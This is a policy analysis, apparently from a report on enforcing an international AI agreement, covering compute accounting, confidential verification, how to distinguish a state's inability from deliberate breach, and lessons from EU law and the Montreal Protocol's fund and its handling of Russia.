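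Under a treaty, a company's report might also have to go through its own government before going abroad. For an incident like this one, the drafter could require the company to tell the victim and its own regulator at the same time. The American think tank IFP has urged Congress to legislate on incident reporting and whistleblower protection together. The combination makes sense because employees who can safely speak up raise *q* for a company tempted to stay quiet.

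### Accounting for computing time

Training runs are harder to check than CFC-11 production because they release no telltale gas into the air. Analysts can spot a large data centre in satellite images and estimate its power supply, but they cannot tell from outside whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to confirm both that developers are using large computing clusters as declared and that there are no undeclared uses. The second task is harder because, as Harack and colleagues explain, a state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it but has no comparable way to prove that it lacks one.

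The limited supply of chips offers a way round this. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips did, inspectors check the record, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left unverified for a violation. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training. In 30 days it has 72 million chip-hours. If inspectors confirm how 90 percent of them were used, the other 7.2 million are enough for about 10^25 operations. That is below a cap of 2.5 × 10^25, so the operator passes.

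Three such months, or three such data centres working together, would leave enough unexplained time for a forbidden run. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the gaps across sites and over time. Faster chips make the problem worse because they can do more computation in each unexplained hour. The calculation would also miss undeclared chips, so it can be no more complete than the register it relies on.

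Inspectors could check a declared use by re-running a sample of the work and comparing the results. Network taps, which record the data passing between chips, could prevent the operator from inventing a harmless workload later. Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chip might take as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside chips would need several years to spread.

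Engineers have started building these systems. The hardware firm Amodo describes its pilot in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot combines network taps and re-running on one rack of Nvidia chips, which is far smaller than a frontier data centre, and Amodo has a commercial interest in the field. Lucid Computing lets a government-funded team attack verification devices and publish the results, including failures. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) wrote in late November that practical arrangements acceptable to both countries still required research and testing. Nothing published so far suggests that the five years Harack and colleagues allowed can be shortened to one.

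The ballast-tank approach might be quicker. Training across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering text queries requires much less. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and only slow connections between groups. The chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. An inspector would check and monitor the cabling without seeing any code. Like the tank rule, this rule would control a proxy for the real concern, and a new training method that needed less communication could defeat it.

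### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

Every check discussed so far reveals information about the party being checked. Most companies in the AI supply chain have economic and political reasons to restrict information severely, as Lawfare points out. Governments also worry about their security. According to Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein obstructed UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack him. A state may therefore refuse inspection even when it has nothing forbidden to hide, which makes refusal hard to interpret.

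How severe this conflict is depends on how sensitive the information is, how much inspectors learn beyond what they need, and what rival intelligence agencies already know. An inspection that reveals nothing new to those agencies does no harm. The most promising answer is to narrow what inspectors learn. Amodo proposes that the parties agree on a few specific claims, such as that certain chips are not training models, and check those while the developer withholds model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), customer data and everything else. On the Chinese side, Dong makes the same point in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, noting that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

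Harack and colleagues explain how this could work for a training run:

1. While the run is under way, trusted hardware produces cryptographic commitments, short strings that fix what the code and data were without disclosing them.
2. The developer later loads the real code and data into a neutral data centre that both sides have built, inspected and secured together.
3. Computers there check that the files match the commitments, so the developer cannot substitute a cleaner version.
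4. They run the agreed tests, and only the results leave the building.

The other side can keep its test questions secret too, which stops a developer from training a model to pass them. But a secret test might contain code designed to steal information, so each side would need a way to examine the other's tests without learning the answers. Nobody has yet built a neutral data centre that two rival powers trust with their best models. Some versions would also rely on security features in the chips, and China would have good reason to doubt chips designed by an American company.

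A government may accept checks on its military chips but not want to reveal their location to an adversary who could target them. Harack and colleagues suggest sealing chips and monitors into containers that the armed forces could move to undisclosed places. Governments could also keep AI data centres away from sensitive bases. Delaying inspections until the information they would reveal is out of date would also protect secrets, but it would lower the chance of discovering a breach in time to respond.

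Even rival companies within one country find such arrangements difficult. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI came close to agreeing to stress-test each other's public models, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Public models are the easiest case, since anyone can already use them.

With existing methods, national reports can support a duty to disclose civilian incidents, as well as chip accounting where inspectors are allowed to count the chips. Licensing results need outside testers with access to the models. A development limit cannot rely on declarations until inspectors can check what large data centres use their chips for.

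## Telling inability from deliberate breach

Suppose a country has declared 100,000 advanced AI chips and inspectors can find only 80,000. Even if their count is reliable, it doesn't explain the gap. Smugglers may have got the missing chips past a customs office too understaffed to check its own entries, or the government may have moved them to a secret site. The other parties have to judge which is more likely before they respond, because the right response in one case does harm in the other.

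The other parties may mistakenly punish a government that was trying to comply. Cutting its aid or trade removes the means it needs to fix the problem, and other governments with the same trouble learn to keep quiet about it. The parties may also mistakenly help a government that broke the rule on purpose. They then pay for part of the breach, lose months while it continues, and perhaps teach the officials hiding the chips what inspectors look for.

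Proponents of the management school mainly want to avoid punishing governments that are unable to comply, while proponents of the enforcement school want to avoid helping governments that may have signed a treaty for the credit without intending to keep it. Tallberg (2002), in *Paths to Compliance*, finds that the two schools' remedies work best together. The European Commission, the EU's executive, starts with funds, extra time and guidance on unclear rules, then moves to legal proceedings and finally to penalties. A government that accepts the help but deliberately stays in breach still ends up in court, so mistaking its breach for inability at first does limited damage, provided the parties can tolerate the delay.

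Some failures are neither clearly inability nor clearly deliberate breach. For example, a government could have the money to staff an AI incident office but spend it on hospitals. In such cases, asking whether help would change what the government does may be more useful than asking what it intended.

### The evidence treaty bodies use

Environmental regimes have had the most practice at telling inability from deliberate breach. *Non-Compliance Procedures and Mechanisms and the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* (Treves, Pineschi and colleagues, 2009) covers 15 procedures, three of them still drafts at the time. The UN Environment Programme's *Compliance-Related Texts and Decisions of Selected Multilateral Environmental Agreements* collects the texts of several, including those for the Montreal Protocol, CITES and the Basel Convention on hazardous waste.

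The Montreal Protocol, the Basel Convention and CITES all let a party report its own compliance problems. Under the Montreal Protocol, a party can report that it cannot fully comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts". The Basel text also covers a party that expects to fail in future, and CITES encourages early warning, with reasons and a request for any help needed. A report is more informative when it comes before anyone has noticed the problem, because the government gives up a chance of going undetected, as Russia did when it warned the Montreal Protocol's parties in 1995. A government that confesses after a newspaper story gives up very little. CITES applies the same idea to late annual reports, and its secretariat can grant an extension only if the party asks in writing, with reasons, before the deadline.

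The next thing to look for is a plan with dates. CITES can ask a party for one that sets out steps, a timetable and a means of judging whether the party has finished. A plan proves little without that last element. Anyone can check whether a government matched all the import records at two named ports by June, whereas a promise to "strengthen customs" is too vague to check.

The pattern of failures can also help distinguish inability from deliberate breach. The Basel and CITES committees consider the cause, type, degree and frequency of a party's difficulties, and the ozone treaty's parties told their committee to report persistent patterns. A weak administration usually fails at many things, whether or not it gains from failing, and some of its errors work against it. The false Soviet whaling returns, by contrast, hid the catches that broke the rules. A chip register that loses only the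 newest chips deserves similar suspicion. But this evidence can mislead, because expensive rules are often hard to administer, so honest failures may also be concentrated in them.

A refused visit is harder to interpret. Under all three treaties, a committee needs a party's invitation or agreement to gather information on its territory, so refusing breaks no rule. Baker and colleagues note that an AI agreement could be stricter. It could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The second option seems better for a first refusal, because the other parties could respond without claiming to know where the chips are.

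A party's conduct after it receives help is probably the best evidence, because it can no longer use inability as an excuse. The Basel committee may recommend a cautionary statement only after it has tried assistance. CITES can recommend suspending trade in protected species when a problem is "unresolved and persistent" and the party "is showing no intention to achieve compliance". It can also recommend suspension when a party has failed to file annual reports for three consecutive years without adequate justification, so its committee doesn't have to judge intentions in those cases.

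### Why EU states break EU law

The EU has enough recorded breaches to test these ideas statistically. When the Commission concludes that a member state has broken EU law, it sends the state a formal finding called a reasoned opinion. If the state does nothing, the Commission can take it to the European Court of Justice. If the state then ignores the judgment, the Commission can ask the court to fine it.

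*Why Noncompliance* (Börzel, 2021) draws on a database of more than 13,300 violations that the EU recorded from 1978 to early 2019. To explain why some states comply less than others, Börzel counted the reasoned opinions that each of the 15 older members received each year from 1979 to 2012, then ran a regression to test whether power or capacity predicted the counts. She measured power by how often a state's votes could turn a losing side into a winning one when governments vote on EU laws, and capacity by national income per head and an index of bureaucratic quality.

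Powerful states broke the law more often and states with good bureaucracies less often, while income per head had no clear effect. On her scales, one more point of voting power went with about 7 percent more reasoned opinions, and one more point of bureaucratic quality with about 4 percent fewer. Four countries illustrate the combinations:

| | Efficient bureaucracy | Inefficient bureaucracy |
|---|---|---|
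| **Powerful** | United Kingdom: good record | Italy: worst record |
| **Less powerful** | Denmark: best record | Greece: almost as bad as Italy |

*Obstinate and Inefficient* (Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010), an earlier study of more than 6,300 violations, reached much the same conclusion. Its finding on income is the most useful for diagnosing a failure. Italy and France are rich but comply about as badly as Greece and Portugal, so a treaty committee should ask whether a state's ministries can work together rather than how much money it has.

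The finding on power is harder to interpret. Börzel takes it to mean that powerful states can bear the consequences of resisting, but voting power largely follows population, and a large country may have more factories and local authorities that can get things wrong. The data also cover only violations the Commission pursued. And states with more Eurosceptic publics had fewer violations, which Börzel attributes partly to their governments using hostile voters to bargain for easier rules. If so, some of the good records may only reflect easy rules, as Downs and colleagues would suspect.

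States also differ in how they act once a breach is detected. *Opinions, Referrals, and Judgments* (Börzel, Hofmann and Panke, 2009) tracks 5,285 reasoned opinions against 12 members between 1978 and 1999. The Commission referred 1,646 of these cases to the court, the court ruled on 808, and only 115 returned to court because the state had not acted on the judgment. Italy, France, Belgium and Greece accounted for 49 percent of the reasoned opinions but 67 percent of the cases that returned to court. Portugal had a poor record at the start, yet it settled its cases in 1.1 years on average, against 2.1 for Italy and 2.0 for Germany. Börzel and colleagues conclude that capacity helps states overcome involuntary breaches, while power enables them to hold out through the proceedings. However, their model explains less at each later stage, and they acknowledge in *Policy Matters But How?* that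 power and capacity leave a substantial part of the variation unexplained.

Germany made a capacity argument even though it had plenty of capacity, with a bureaucracy about as good as Britain's. In 1990 the other members outvoted it on a law giving citizens access to environmental information. Its local authorities feared that requests would overload them, and Germany held out against correct implementation for almost ten years.

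A quick settlement doesn't prove that the original breach was innocent, because a party that corrects itself under threat, without any help, could probably have complied all along. Mbaye (2010), using nearly 40 years of EU cases, finds that officials can overcome a lack of political will once they face judicial proceedings. In its dispute with the Commission over its 2019 budget, Italy cut its planned deficit from 2.4 to 2.04 percent of national income after months of pressure and falling credit ratings, and it did so without outside help.

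### What a refused visit is worth

The other parties can combine such evidence using Bayes' rule, which shows how far a new fact should change a probability. Take the country with 20,000 missing chips, and suppose the only explanations are incapacity and defection. Before asking for a visit, the other parties put the chance of defection at 20 percent. They then ask to see a warehouse, and the government refuses. Suppose a defector would refuse 60 percent of the time, and a government that had merely lost track of its chips 15 percent of the time. The probability of defection is now

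(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 0.12 / 0.24 = 0.5.

Out of 100 such countries, 20 would be defectors, and 12 of those would refuse the visit. The other 80 would be incapable of complying, and 12 of those would also refuse. Had the government accepted the visit, the probability that it was a defector would have fallen to about 0.11, even before the inspection began.

Whether 0.5 is high enough to change the response depends on what each error costs. If misplaced punishment costs *W* and misplaced help costs *B*, the parties should switch from help to punishment when the probability of defection exceeds

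*W* / (*W* + *B*).

Suppose *W* is 30. If the register exists only to help customs officers, the harm from helping a cheat might be 10, so the threshold is 30 / 40, or 0.75, and the parties should go on helping after the refusal. If the register supports a limit on frontier development, the harm from helping a cheat might be 90. The threshold is then 30 / 120, or 0.25, and the same refusal is more than enough to change the response.

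The result depends heavily on how often an innocent government would refuse. If the warehouse stood inside a naval base, that figure might be 40 percent instead of 15, and a refusal would raise the probability of defection only from 0.2 to 0.27. The parties should therefore offer a less intrusive check before they draw conclusions. The result also depends on the starting estimate. For a country with a great deal to gain from hidden chips, the parties might start at 0.5, and a refusal would raise that to 0.8 if innocent governments refused 15 percent of the time.

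Rival governments will not agree on such numbers during a dispute, but they might agree beforehand on which error they fear more under each obligation. That is enough to set a rough threshold.

### How deadlines expose a false excuse

A deliberate violator can produce most of the evidence that would suggest it was unable to comply. It can confess to a minor lapse, show inspectors a run-down customs office, ask for training and submit a plan to comply within 18 months. If the hidden chips are worth 10 units a month to it, keeping them for those 18 months is worth 180 units, and it also receives the aid.

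Conditions with deadlines can help distinguish inability from deliberate breach, but only if the early ones are harder for a cheat to meet than for an honest party. A cheat can train 50 customs officers without revealing its hidden chips. Letting inspectors compare the electricity use of every large data centre with the chip register is a better test, because a government that has only lost track of its chips can easily agree to it, while one that is hiding them would be exposed. If that step is due after three months, the cheat has to give up the chips or miss the deadline, having gained at most 30.

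Suppose the country with the customs register receives its help and then misses such a date. If 70 percent of defectors but only 20 percent of incapable governments would miss it, the probability of defection rises from 0.5 to about 0.78, just over the threshold of 0.75. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the calculation treats the refusal and the missed date as independent evidence, and a secretive but honest government might refuse a visit and withhold electricity records for the same reason.

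A missed deadline is evidence of deliberate breach only if the party could have met it. The time allowed should therefore run from when the help arrives, not from when donors promise it, and a party should be able to get one extension if it asks in advance, as under CITES. Donors can also pay in instalments, releasing each one after inspectors confirm the previous step.

The three years that CITES allows for missing reports would be far too long for AI. At the doubling rate that METR estimated, AI time horizons would grow about a thousandfold in that time. No government can rebuild a customs service in a few weeks, so the first steps required of it should depend more on its permission than on its skill. Even a very weak government can hand over records and let inspectors in.

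### Due diligence in AI cases

Companies and smugglers, not governments, will cause many of the breaches of an AI agreement. International law imposes a duty of due diligence on a state, which means taking reasonable steps to stop those under its jurisdiction from causing the harm that the rule is meant to prevent. It doesn't generally hold the state responsible for everything private people do on its territory, and a state can meet its duty and still fail to prevent the harm.

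International courts have worked out much of what this involves. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The court let Britain use circumstantial evidence to show that Albania knew about the mines, because Albania controlled the area and Britain could hardly gather direct proof there. But it didn't presume that Albania knew merely because the mines were in its waters. In 2007, in a case about the duty to prevent genocide, the court said that the duty depends on how much influence a state has over those responsible, and that a state which did nothing cannot excuse itself by showing that its efforts would have failed. A tribunal on seabed mining held in 2011 that riskier activities call for greater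 diligence, and that the standard can rise as technology changes.

The table applies this to five ways in which a party could end up in breach of an AI agreement.

| Case | Suggests inability | Suggests deliberate breach | First step to demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | Officials seize shipments and share sellers' names | Missing chips turn up in state-linked data centres | Import and resale records |
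| Stolen model weights | The developer met agreed security rules, and the state warned others quickly | The state ignored warnings, or its own agencies run the copy | Securing other copies and warning partners |
| Private laboratory over the limit | The firm hid the run, and the regulator stopped it on learning of it | The regulator knew and waited | Halting the run |
| Open release of a forbidden model | The firm published without telling the regulator | The regulator approved the release | Suspending the firm's further releases |
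| Hidden state project | Very little | The project itself | Stopping work and opening the site |

An open release is the hardest case to remedy, because once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and neither aid nor punishment will recall the copies. The state has to take reasonable steps before publication, so the other parties should check whether it had a licensing rule and enforced it against earlier releases.

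The theft of model weights can involve two states. The developer's home state has to show that it required decent security, and the state where a stolen copy is running has to show that it tried to shut that copy down. A state that does neither after a warning has failed in its duty, even if it had no part in the theft.

A state is responsible for what its own agencies do, even when they exceed their orders, so it cannot excuse a hidden state project by showing that it exercised due diligence. A government that blames a rogue military laboratory may be telling the truth, and its partners may respond more gently if it closes the laboratory at once, but the state has still breached the agreement.

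### "We could not control the firm"

Inability is a weak excuse for a leading AI state. It has only a few frontier developers to watch, and their largest data centres need so much power and so many chips that officials can hardly overlook them. Governments that already control chip exports or make developers register their models will struggle to argue that they couldn't find a very large training run at home or order the company to stop it.

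A state may say that it lacks the legal power to comply. States generally cannot use their own law as an excuse for breaking a treaty, and whether to pass the necessary law is mostly their own choice. But a government can be temporarily unable to comply if a court suspends its order or regional authorities defy it. Börzel describes how several French regions and departments introduced a French-language rule for workers on publicly funded building sites in 2016, in breach of EU law on free movement. A treaty could avoid many of these disputes by requiring each state with frontier developers to show, before it joins, that a named official can halt a training run.

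A claim of inability is more plausible from a country that hosts a foreign company's data centre and has no engineers who can tell training from ordinary use. Its government may depend on the company for jobs and know little about what the chips are doing. But a lower standard for such countries would encourage developers to move there. The seabed tribunal generally held rich and poor states to the same duties to prevent mining companies from seeking out lenient sponsors. Instead of lowering the standard, an AI agreement could divide the work. The company's home state would be responsible for the company's conduct, the chip exporter would provide sales records, and the host would open the site to inspectors paid by other parties.

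The drafter can set the burden of proof to reflect these differences. When a state first fails to file incident reports or maintain a stand-alone chip register, the other parties could presume that it was unable to comply and offer help, with conditions to be met by set dates. Under a development limit, a state with its own frontier developers would have to show that it used its powers in time. Otherwise, the other parties could treat the forbidden run as a deliberate breach.

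## When to help a state comply: the Montreal Protocol's fund and committee

A government that cannot comply needs a place to report it, and the other parties need money if they decide to help. The Montreal Protocol has had a committee and a fund for these purposes since the early 1990s. Its hardest early case was Russia, a major producer of ozone-depleting chemicals, which warned that it would miss its deadline.

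### How a case moves through the committee

The diplomats who wrote the protocol in 1987 put off deciding what to do about noncompliance. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, describes how the United States proposed a detailed procedure near the end of the talks, which some European delegates took for a tactic to clutter the agenda. The treaty included only a short article on noncompliance, and the parties adopted a trial procedure in 1990 and a final one in 1992.

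A party with doubts about another's compliance can submit them in writing, and a party can also report itself. The secretariat can raise a problem too, though it has been very reluctant to do so. Nobody filed a case by any of these routes until 1995.

Cases go to the Implementation Committee, made up of ten parties chosen for geographical balance. Its members act for their governments, not as independent experts. A party can attend when the committee discusses its case but cannot help draft or adopt the recommendation. This rule soon mattered, because UNEP's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (1995) lists Russia and Bulgaria among the members present when the committee took up a warning from them and three other countries.

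The committee looks for an amicable solution and sends its recommendation to the yearly Meeting of the Parties, which decides. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, gives the "indicative list" of measures open to the meeting:

- **Assistance**, such as money, technology, training and help with collecting data.
- **Cautions.**
- **Suspension of rights and privileges** under the protocol, including those on trade, production and funding.

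Even before it had any formal cases, the committee met regularly to go through the secretariat's list of missing reports. It invited 16 parties that had persistently failed to report to come and explain why. Four did not cooperate, but half of those it questioned brought some data or sent it shortly before the meeting. Mauritania held out until the committee recommended removing its status as a developing country under the protocol, which would have ended its funding, and then sent the data within days.

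A missing report is easy to correct, however, and Victor finds that the committee's direct influence was evident only where parties could comply fairly easily. Governments had deliberately kept its powers weak. Some doubted they could meet their own obligations, and the United States lost enthusiasm for a strong procedure because it did not want to be found in breach over its payments to the fund. The drafters of an AI agreement should expect similar resistance from the governments most likely to come before its committee.

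### What the Multilateral Fund pays for

The parties set up the Multilateral Fund in 1990 with an initial $240 million. Richer countries pay into it, an executive committee approves the spending, and four agencies, including the World Bank, carry out the projects. To qualify, a country must be classed as developing and keep its use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals below a per-person limit. Qualifying countries also had ten extra years to phase out the main CFCs.

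The fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of switching to a safer process, less any savings. One example is a grant to Arnest, a Russian maker of aerosol cans, which came from a different fund that applied the Multilateral Fund's standards. The World Bank's *Ozone Depleting Substance Consumption Phase-Out Project* (1999) puts the investment at $15.8 million, mainly for new filling lines, gas storage and fire protection. Arnest expected to save $1.9 million in running costs, which left an incremental cost of $13.9 million. The grant covered $5.65 million, or about $2.30 for each kilogram of yearly CFC use that it ended, and Arnest had to cover the rest.

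Paying polluters to stop can encourage others to start polluting, so the fund's executive committee decided in 1995 not to fund the conversion of any capacity installed after 28 July of that year. An AI fund that paid to convert or close data centres would also need a cut-off date, or developers could build new ones to collect the grant.

The ceiling also gave countries near it a reason to report low figures. Kuwait was over the limit for 1993, then submitted corrected data that put it under and blamed a typographical error. The protocol counts a country's use as production plus imports minus exports, so the large exports Kuwait had reported lowered its figure. The committee wanted to know where those exports had gone before it would consider Kuwait's request.

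The protocol has phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Most current work concerns hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that replaced CFCs but warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties have met their first targets for reducing HFCs, and that the fund has approved $174.5 million for initial plans in 91 countries, an average of about $1.9 million each.

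The fund's budget is shrinking. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. The previous three-year budget was the largest ever, at just under $1 billion, according to *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges* from IISD, a think tank that follows environmental negotiations. The protocol's expert panel had put the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The carried-over money suggests that some recipients cannot spend grants as fast as donors provide them, so the shortfall may matter less than it appears to. The committee has also had political trouble. IISD reports that a dispute over who should fill an Eastern European seat held up the parties' 2025 meeting.

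### Russia asks for time and money

Russia first warned the parties in October 1994 that it might miss the deadline of 1 January 1996 for ending the production and use of CFCs. In May 1995 it made a statement on behalf of itself, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, and its prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, followed with a letter. The committee decided to treat the statement and letter as a formal submission, although Russia had not called either one that, and Russia accepted the decision.

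Russia asked for up to five more years to comply, for money and technical help, and for no new limits on its exports. It argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had joined the protocol, although Russia itself had ratified the tighter rules of 1990. It called the Soviet collapse force majeure, an event beyond its control that excused it from its obligations. It also complained that it had to support countries that were by some measures richer than Russia. By 1996 it owed the Multilateral Fund more than $54 million. Werksman notes that Russia was lobbying at the same time to join the OECD, a group of rich countries.

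The claim of incapacity was at least partly true. Russia was the only one of the five that had not reported its data, and its delegate told the committee that the information was scattered among several agencies. Until 1995 there had been no strict controls on the borders between the former Soviet republics. The protocol's experts expected a delay of about four years, but they also thought Russia would continue to see an advantage in making the old chemicals because it had no factories for the substitutes. An AI committee should expect to deal often with states that, like Russia, lack the means to comply and also have something to gain from delay.

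The committee and Russia could not agree on monitoring or trade, so the proposal went to the parties' meeting in December 1995 without Russia's full consent. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18* gives the terms. Russia could export the chemicals to industrialised parties in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, if it made sure they did not resell them. It had to report every year on its progress and trade. The parties recommended aid, but if questions arose about Russia's reports or actions, the money was to be paid only once Russia had settled them with the committee.

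Russia objected strongly and demanded a vote. It said that the indicative list ran from mild to severe measures and that the parties had to try the milder ones before restricting trade. The parties still adopted the decision "by consensus", following their practice that a single objector cannot block consensus. Werksman thinks that adopting the decision over Russia's objection may matter more for the protocol's future than what the decision said. An AI agreement should say whether its measures must be tried in order, and it should deny a party a veto over its own case.

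Technically, Russia had not yet violated the protocol, and the decision noted that it was in compliance for 1995. The decision was also vague about exports, listing what Russia could do and leaving the parties to infer what was prohibited. From July 1996, Russia exported only to developing countries and the Commonwealth, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/31*. That 1997 decision found Russia in noncompliance for 1996 but still recommended that aid continue.

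Russia was not eligible for the Multilateral Fund, so the grants came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a separate international fund for environmental projects. The GEF set aside up to $60 million in three instalments. Before releasing the second, it required confirmation from the ozone secretariat that Russia had answered the committee's questions satisfactorily.

Most of this money went to companies that used the chemicals. The World Bank raised $19 million from donors to close the factories that made them, and proposed adding $8.5 million from the GEF. The seven producers would get 30 percent of their compensation once all of them had signed agreements, and 70 percent after independent experts had verified that every plant was permanently closed. A producer that held out to take over the others' customers would therefore lose the money for everyone, including itself. The government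 also had to ban production by law before the grant took effect.

Russia ended most CFC production in 2000, almost five years late. It kept making small amounts for medical aerosols and the aerospace industry under exemptions that the parties approved each year.

### Aid, conditions or economic collapse

According to the World Bank's summary, Russian production fell from 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to 12,070 in 1998. Its detailed table lists 12,070 as the 1998 quota and 12,464 as the actual output. The difference is small, but the yearly figures show when production fell.

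| Year | Output (tonnes) | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 118,000 | Peak production |
| 1992 | 66,515 | First full year after the Soviet collapse |
| 1995 | 44,865 | Russia's joint statement; the parties' decision in December |
| 1996 | 18,150 | Production quotas; export limits from July; grant agreement in September |
| 1997 | 15,181 | Import and export licensing fully in place |
| 1998 | 12,464 | Arnest finishes its switch away from CFCs |

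About 69 percent of the fall came before 1996, too early for the December 1995 decision to have caused it. Another 25 percent came during 1996, but the grant can't explain much of that, because Russia did not sign the agreement until the end of September. The new quotas can't either, because output was only a third of what they allowed. The export limits may have had some effect.

The World Bank managed the grants and had an interest in crediting them, but it attributes the decline in Russia's use of ozone-depleting substances mainly to the slump in Russian industry. By early 1999 the grants had ended about 2,500 tonnes of yearly use, while Russia's total yearly use had fallen by more than 33,000 tonnes since 1992–93. At least one large aerosol maker had switched away from these substances without a grant.

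The GEF Evaluation Office's later *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2009) makes a stronger case for the aid. It compared Russia's use of the chemicals with the size of its economy. From 1990 to 1996 the two fell together, with a correlation of 0.98. From 1997 to 2000 the correlation was −0.68, which the evaluators read as a sign that the aid had separated growth from pollution. But the second correlation rests on only four years of data, so it could easily have arisen by chance. The evaluators also acknowledge that the GEF's totals for some countries included chemicals that companies had phased out at their own expense.

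Aid probably did more to prevent a recovery in production than to cause the decline. In the late 1990s Russia's factories could still have made about 143,000 tonnes a year, more than eleven times their 1998 output, and the economy began to grow strongly in 1999. Nobody can know how many factories would have started up again, since world demand was shrinking, but closing them cost $27.5 million, or about 20 cents per kilogram of annual capacity, which was a low price for removing that risk.

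The conditions had a clearer effect on Russia's administration than on its output. By 1998 the government had production quotas, trade licences and a working system for reporting data, all of which donors or the committee had pressed for. But the unit that managed the phase-out closed in 2004 when the project ended, and the GEF Evaluation Office later found that CFCs, probably smuggled, were easy to buy in Russia.

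The process took about six years from the first warning to the closures, and the parties needed 14 months to reach their first decision. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November 2026, it would grow about fifteenfold in those 14 months. An AI fund would therefore need to have money and experts available before anyone asked for help.

### Why ozone was a favourable case

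The phase-out offered unusually large benefits for its cost. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The benefit estimate depends heavily on how lives saved many decades later are valued, but benefits would exceed costs even if that estimate were a hundred times too high. The agency also estimated that the United States would gain about $1.4 trillion by making the cuts alone. A country that gains from acting alone has little reason to cheat, whatever other countries do.

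In 1997, Canada's environment department more cautiously estimated the global costs at $235 billion and the benefits to fisheries, farming and materials at $459 billion, excluding any effects on health.

Costs were low partly because substitutes existed and some saved money. Aerosol makers could use hydrocarbon gases, which is why Arnest expected lower running costs. It also helped that a few projects could deliver most of the reduction. In Russia, five aerosol projects accounted for 88 percent of the reduction the World Bank was aiming for, at an average of $3.38 a kilogram. Elsewhere in the region, UN agencies had to reach large numbers of small refrigerator-repair businesses, at about $35 a kilogram.

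Some manufacturers also stood to gain from the phase-out. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. A company able to develop substitutes could expect to sell more of them, at higher prices, once cheap CFCs were gone. Russian producers had no such prospect, so donors had to pay them to close. The protocol's ban on trade with non-parties gave governments another reason to remain in it.

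Only part of this carries over to AI. Frontier developers are few, as CFC producers were. A company that already pays for careful testing may want the law to make its rivals pay for it too, much as DuPont had reason to want a worldwide rule. But nobody has a comparable estimate of the harm an AI agreement would prevent, and a company told to stop developing a frontier model has no equally profitable substitute to sell.

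### What an AI fund could buy

Help makes most sense for countries that want to comply and lack the people to do it.

| Purchase | Who would need it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Incident offices and regulators | Countries with few AI specialists | The office closes when the grant ends |
| Model testing | Countries that license advanced systems | Trained testers leave for better pay |
| Security for model weights | Countries that host valuable models | A well-protected site is harder for outsiders to check |
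| Access to compute | Countries without large data centres | The recipient uses it for forbidden work |

A fund the size of the new ozone budget could afford about 150 incident offices for three years. Each would cost $4.5 million over that period, assuming 30 staff at $50,000 a year each. The same fund could buy only about 23 clusters of a thousand chips. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, each cluster would cost $30 million, excluding buildings and electricity.

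An office is harder to keep running than to open. The ozone project in Kazakhstan supplied equipment for recovering halon, a fire-fighting chemical, and trained two experts to use it. Both left, nobody replaced them, and the equipment probably stood idle after 2003. The project also trained 61 of the country's 5,000 or so customs officers. AI testers would be even easier to lose, because private companies want the same skills. Smaller countries might do better to share a regional testing centre, and donors could gradually reduce their share of the salaries as each government took over paying them.

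The Russian payment schedule would also need changing. Holding back 70 percent works when the recipient only has to stop doing something, but a government that has to hire staff and buy equipment needs most of the money early. An AI fund should therefore pay in smaller installments, each tied to something inspectors can check, such as a regulator's first completed test.

An AI fund would need to set its eligibility rules as carefully as its payments. China counts as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol, so a fund that copied the protocol's list without a ceiling could end up paying one of the two leading AI powers to set up a regulator. A ceiling based on the computing power in a country would avoid this, but as with Kuwait, countries just above it would be tempted to report fewer chips.

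### Why money will not hold back a frontier state

Russia is a weak precedent for paying a major AI producer to stop. Its factories were running at less than a tenth of capacity and their market was disappearing, so their owners gave up little. A frontier AI company would give up its most valuable business, and its government might think that it was losing military strength too.

In the earlier example of a rich country under a development limit, the country gains 100 by cheating and loses 130 in trade and reputation if caught. With an even chance of detection, the threat of losing aid would deter cheating only if the aid were worth at least 70 to the country, more than half of what it already stands to lose. Few legislatures would vote to send that much money to a rival, and the offer would reward whichever state had built the most dangerous systems. Aid could work where the gain from cheating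 is much smaller, for instance if a country with one modest developer agreed to stop short of the frontier.

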